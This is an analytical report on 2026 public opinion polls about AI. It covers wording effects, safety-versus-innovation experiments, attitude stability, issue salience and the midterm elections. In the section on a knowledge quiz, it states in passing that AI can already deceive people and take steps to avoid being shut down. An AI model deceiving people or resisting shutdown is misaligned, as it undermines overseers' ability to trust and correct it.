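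Across the seven countries, people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans, Britons and Germans had the strongest preference for safety. Americans also preferred government to technology firms but had no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the almost even split Fox News found five months later.

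The 12 points understate how often people chose safety over innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time. That is still well below the 80% of Americans who prefer caution in some ordinary polls. The US figure is probably higher than 60%, because the average includes China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest. But respondents also had a harder task than in an ordinary poll, because they had to weigh three features at once. And even the proposals that favoured innovation were a form of regulation, which made them less alarming than having no rules.

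Inattention probably weakened the measured preferences too. In the United States, 43.5% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick two particular answers. Across all seven countries, preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%. That gap of almost 12 points is about as large as the effect of aiming at safety. It doesn't distort the comparison between safety and innovation, because each was equally likely to come first, but order can distort the results of a poll that always lists the same option first. In AIPI's questions, both bans came second when they won and first when they lost, so a preference for the first option can't explain why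 support fell.

Earlier questions also affected the answers. The preference for government over technology firms was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of comparisons than in the first, a difference as large as the average preference itself. The preference for safety hardly depended on the order.

### Ranking the effects

The table ranks the main effects by size. For the experiment on war risks it gives the change in the share who agreed.

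| What changed | Source | Result | Difference | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative to a ban on more powerful AI | AIPI | 63% to 21% for the ban | 42 points | Same people, both versions |
| The description of AI and the range of answers about good and harm | Rethink Priorities and Monmouth | 9% to 48% expecting more good | 39 points | Separate polls |
| A 50-year deadline and a finer scale for extinction | Rethink Priorities and YouGov | 44% to 22% calling it likely | 22 points | Separate polls |
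| The alternative to a ban on local data centres | AIPI | 57% to 38% for the ban | 19 points | Probably the same people, both versions |
| A proposal's aim, safety or innovation | Lundgren and Tallberg | 56% to 44% choosing it | 12 points | Randomised, seven countries |
| A proposal's position in the pair | Lundgren and Tallberg | 56% to 44% choosing it | 12 points | Randomised, seven countries |
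| Arguments about a six-month pause | YouGov | 58% to 61% for the pause | 3 points | Separate groups, one survey |
| An article on the risks of war | Zhang and Dafoe | 49% to 46% for military investment | 3 points | Randomised |
| Deadlines for AI's effect on jobs | Zhang and Dafoe | No clear change | About 0 | Randomised |

Lundgren and Tallberg's results are the strongest evidence. They randomised the features, registered their main hypotheses in advance and found the same preference for safety in all three areas of AI. YouGov's test of the pause question is simple and convincing, but it covers only three versions of one question. The effect of the war risks article is less certain, because it was small and could be due to chance.

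AIPI's results are weaker evidence than an experiment would give, but a 42-point fall is far too large for question order to explain, and it fits a ranking of the three policies that many people could reasonably hold. The 19-point fall for data centres is probably real too, though its exact size is less certain. The comparisons between Rethink Priorities and other pollsters are the weakest evidence, because the samples changed along with the questions. Only the largest of those differences is clearly larger than the 15-point gap between two polls with nearly the same wording.

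None of these experiments varied whether a question mentioned losing the lead to China. We can't infer how much mentioning it would matter from the small effects of the 2018 articles, because losing the lead is a drawback of the policy itself. Mentioning it is more like AIPI's change of alternative than like adding an argument for or against the policy. A pollster could measure the effect by asking everyone about the same safety rule and telling a random half that it would let China move ahead.

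## How firmly are these views held, and do they affect votes?

Most Americans have probably never had to decide whether their country should fall behind China to make AI safer, but most answer when pollsters ask. Some report a view they already held. Others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and might have answered differently an hour later. Political scientists call an answer with no real view behind it a non-attitude.

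Poll percentages can look steady and sensible even when respondents have no real opinion, because people tend to react to the same words in the same way. A large majority is therefore not enough to show that a view is settled. People with a settled view should rarely say they are "not sure", give much the same answer months later, sometimes raise the subject unprompted, and sometimes act on their view.

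### "Not sure"

The share of people who answer "not sure" depends heavily on whether the pollster offers that option. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and only 1% had no opinion. When it asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% weren't sure. The gap is probably because the first question had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion picked one of the three answers.

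Annenberg used the same answer options to ask what effect AI would have on several areas of life over the next ten years, so the shares who weren't sure can be compared more fairly. They were 10% for medical research, 17% for the economy, 26% for household utility costs and 30% for relations between the United States and China. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 40% had no answer on China. Similarly, a third of adults couldn't tell Pew which country is ahead, and three in ten voters took no side on open release. Americans seem to have firmer views on AI's overall effect on the country, on which only 9% were unsure.

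The China result is also easy to misread because the item's label changed. In a later document, the Annenberg Public Policy Center labels it "U.S. competition with China" and reports that 43% expected a negative effect and 5% a positive one. If respondents saw the original label, they were predicting worse relations with China, which could happen even if the United States were winning. The later label could lead readers to conclude instead that Americans expect AI to weaken their country against China.

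### Asking the same people twice

Annenberg asked a panel some of its questions again in June and July 2026, and 1,241 people answered both times. The surveys were four months apart, long enough for most people to forget their first answers. The table shows the totals for each survey, the average change among people who took both, and the correlation between their first and second answers, which would be 1 if the first predicted the second perfectly.

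| Item | February–March | June–July | Change among the same people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 points | 0.55 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 points | n/a |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8% | 8% | −0.6 points | n/a |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 points | 0.64 |
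| Used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% | 16% | n/a | 0.66 |

Apart from opposition to data centres, the share of respondents holding each opinion hardly changed. But these shares can stay steady even when many people change their minds, if they do so in opposite directions. The 42% who expected a negative effect in the spring and the 39% who did in the summer could be almost entirely the same people or entirely different people. If they were entirely different, four in five respondents would have moved into or out of that group.

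The correlation of 0.64 shows that the truth lies between these extremes. If answers followed a bell curve, the share of people who ended up on the other side of the midpoint would be

share switching sides = arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation. For 0.64 this gives 28%, compared with 50% if everyone had answered at random. The formula is only a rough guide, because Annenberg used a five-point scale, and someone who hesitates between "equal" and "somewhat negative" can switch without really changing their mind. The correlation also covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because the others were unsure at least once, so it leaves out those with the least settled views.

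Even so, people's expectations about AI were almost as consistent between the surveys as their reports of how often they used it. Those reports describe their behavior, although some people's habits will have changed in the meantime. By this measure, the typical respondent does not make up an answer about AI's overall effect on the spot.

Views on data centres had the lowest correlation, but this doesn't mean people were answering at random. Random answers would mostly cancel out, whereas opposition rose by 12 points in four months, far more than chance would produce. Opposition had already been growing for some time; Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 Heatmap poll in which the public was evenly split. People seem to have been making up their minds as the subject became familiar, with some changing their views more than others.

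Shaw, one of Fox News' pollsters, says in *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) that "attitudes about AI efficacy and regulation remain fluid". Annenberg's totals on regulation show little sign of this, but Annenberg published no correlation for that question, so many people could have switched sides without changing the totals much. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, the race with China or open release in either survey. Views on those subjects may be much less stable than views on AI's overall effect, especially where many people are unsure.

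### Do people who know more think differently?

People can hold a stable view that rests on a misunderstanding. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey also tested what people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette listed abilities such as translating correctly, feeling genuine emotions and running a successful company, and asked respondents whether AI already had each one, would gain it within a certain number of years, or never would. Their answers gave them a score out of 16. Bryson Gillette doesn't say who paid for the survey.

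| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Superhuman AI should never exist, or only once people confirm it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

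Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI's current abilities are more likely to support stronger regulation. The last row of the table supports this, but the rest of the evidence is mixed. Low scorers also ranked heavily regulated development first, with an immediate pause second. The pause wasn't in the top three among high scorers, whose favourite approach was regulation similar to that for pharmaceuticals. But low scorers were more willing to let technology companies decide how to develop advanced AI.

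The test may exaggerate the link between knowledge and caution. Bryson Gillette marked respondents correct for saying that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Both answers are right, but someone who already thinks AI is dangerous could guess them without knowing the evidence. High scorers were also older and better educated than average, and the published figures don't adjust for age or education.

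Low scorers responded less strongly to almost everything, including the benefits of AI. Some of them may have been paying less attention, which would both lower their scores and weaken their opinions. If so, the differences in the table partly reflect whether people have a view at all. That would still suggest that fear of advanced AI is not mainly a product of careless answers.

Frequent AI users resembled the low scorers. Among daily users, 39% supported unrestricted development, the same share as among low scorers, as did 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. High scorers used AI about as much as everyone else, so frequent use doesn't seem to teach people much about what AI can do. Frequent users do view AI more favourably, though people who like AI are also more likely to use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively,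 compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month.

### What people bring up themselves

Open questions avoid suggesting ideas to respondents. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April 2026, and the firm transcribed and sorted them. The first question was, "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?"

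The largest group, 33%, was concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. Neither extinction nor China was among them. "A few respondents" remarked that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it, which seems to be the closest anyone came to mentioning loss of control. Slingshot's summary gives no counts for these subjects, so they may have come up more often than this suggests, but most people clearly didn't think of them first.

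Some answers were vague enough to fit several fears. A man from Ohio told Slingshot Strategies that AI could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands", which could mean anything from fraud to biological weapons. A man from New Jersey said of his support for AI, "I don't know how much longer I will be able to support it."

Only Slingshot's opening question was free of prompts. It later quoted Elon Musk calling AI an existential risk and an AI executive predicting that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear, and people unsurprisingly then talked about those dangers. Its questions on war show how easily such details can change an answer. Respondents leaned against using AI in war after hearing that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But more supported using AI in war than opposed it after hearing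 that it had quickly helped to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. Many apparently had no fixed view of military AI and judged each example separately.

People who don't mention extinction may still take it seriously, since those asked how they feel about AI are likely to start with things they have seen, such as fake videos or layoffs. The more common worries also rank highest when pollsters list possible harms. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online, 58% jobs and 51% the accuracy of online information.

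Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms like these. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence that worrying about catastrophe doesn't make people worry less about immediate harms, though catastrophic risks could still take newspaper space or time in Congress away from those harms. It also suggests that concern about catastrophe is fairly easy to raise, at least for the duration of a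 survey.

### One issue among many

AI does even worse when people name the country's most important political issue. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (June 2026), voters answered in a few words of their own, and about a third named the economy. Climate was listed as a category, with 1% of answers, but AI was not, so AI accounted for at most the 6% grouped as "other".

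Results are similar when people can choose only one or two issues from a list. In May 2026, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). In *The Argument*'s poll a few weeks later, 6% put AI among their top two issues.

In that poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought so and included it. So only around 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of voters as a whole. If people held this belief the way they hold beliefs about their own finances, it should have affected their choice of issues far more.

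The most obvious explanation is that the belief is shallow. Some people may instead picture extinction as decades away and worry about next month's rent, or think politicians can do nothing about it. But these explanations would have to apply to nearly everyone who thought extinction likely, so many of the 27% probably had not thought very hard about their answers.

At the start of 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It had overtaken climate change, guns and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. But in a survey that spring for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important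 issues.

AI looks much more important when people can choose as many issues as they like. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in an October AP-NORC poll counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. The article also cites a Gallup poll that month in which 30% of registered voters called data centre construction extremely important to their vote.

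### The 2026 midterms

Poll results about the November 2026 congressional elections depend just as much on the question asked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and an October NBC News poll in which only 3% named them as the country's most important issue. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports a webinar in which Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said the firm had found after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

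| Poll | What respondents were choosing | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | The top priority for Congress | AI | 1% |
| Mills (Cygnal), after the election | What drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| Reason (NBC News), October 2026 | The country's most important issue | AI data centres | 3% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Their top two issues | AI | 6% |
| EconoTimes (Gallup), October 2026 | Whether it was extremely important to their vote | Data centres | 30% |
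| EconoTimes (AP-NORC), October 2026 | Whether it was among the most important issues in their vote | AI | 35% |
| Reason (exit polls), November 2026 | Whether it was a crucial or major factor in their vote | AI data centres | Over 50% |

These figures are consistent because voters can call many issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. In 2026, about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as their top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). The small percentages are the better guide to whether AI decided votes for Congress.

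Some coverage gave AI a larger role. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning had records in favour of speeding up AI. But Republicans in Congress generally supported data centres, so Newsweek would need to show that those with such records lost more often than other Republicans in similar seats. The party was also unpopular for many other reasons. Reason magazine adds that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though it suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, leaving voters little choice on the issue.

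Party loyalty seems to have influenced votes more than opposition to data centres did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for their own party's candidates.

Mills reports that when voters could decide on data centres separately, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. This is the clearest case of people acting on an opinion about AI, and it shows that they weren't making up their answers to pollsters.

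It is much weaker evidence of views on catastrophic risk. Reason describes electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centres, and Mills also mentions water and the environment. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thinks wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the data centres. He may well be right, but ballots don't record how many voters were thinking about extinction rather than their bills.

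Voters who did fear a catastrophe had little chance to express that fear in their vote. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI and found that the average Democrat and the average Republican were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres. If both candidates have similar positions on AI safety, a voter who cares only about that issue has no reason to prefer either.

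SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that people who truly expected AI to destroy humanity would protest or stop using it. It notes that only about 300 people joined what organisers called the largest protest on AI safety, in London in February 2026. The turnout is a fair sign of how few people feel strongly enough to march, though the protest was in another country and took place before the September warnings. Chatbot use is weaker evidence of how people feel, because one person giving it up would not make extinction less likely. The post also notes that AI was not among the 16 worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey, but Gallup wrote that list, so respondents could not choose AI.

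Many voters say they want politicians to deal with AI even though it doesn't decide their vote. Buchanan said that people in Cygnal's poll put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries for Democrats to crack down on. In Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% called it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and the question combined safety rules with jobs, which people care about anyway. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. A close race between a supporter and an opponent of that bill would be a better test of whether fear of catastrophe can change votes.
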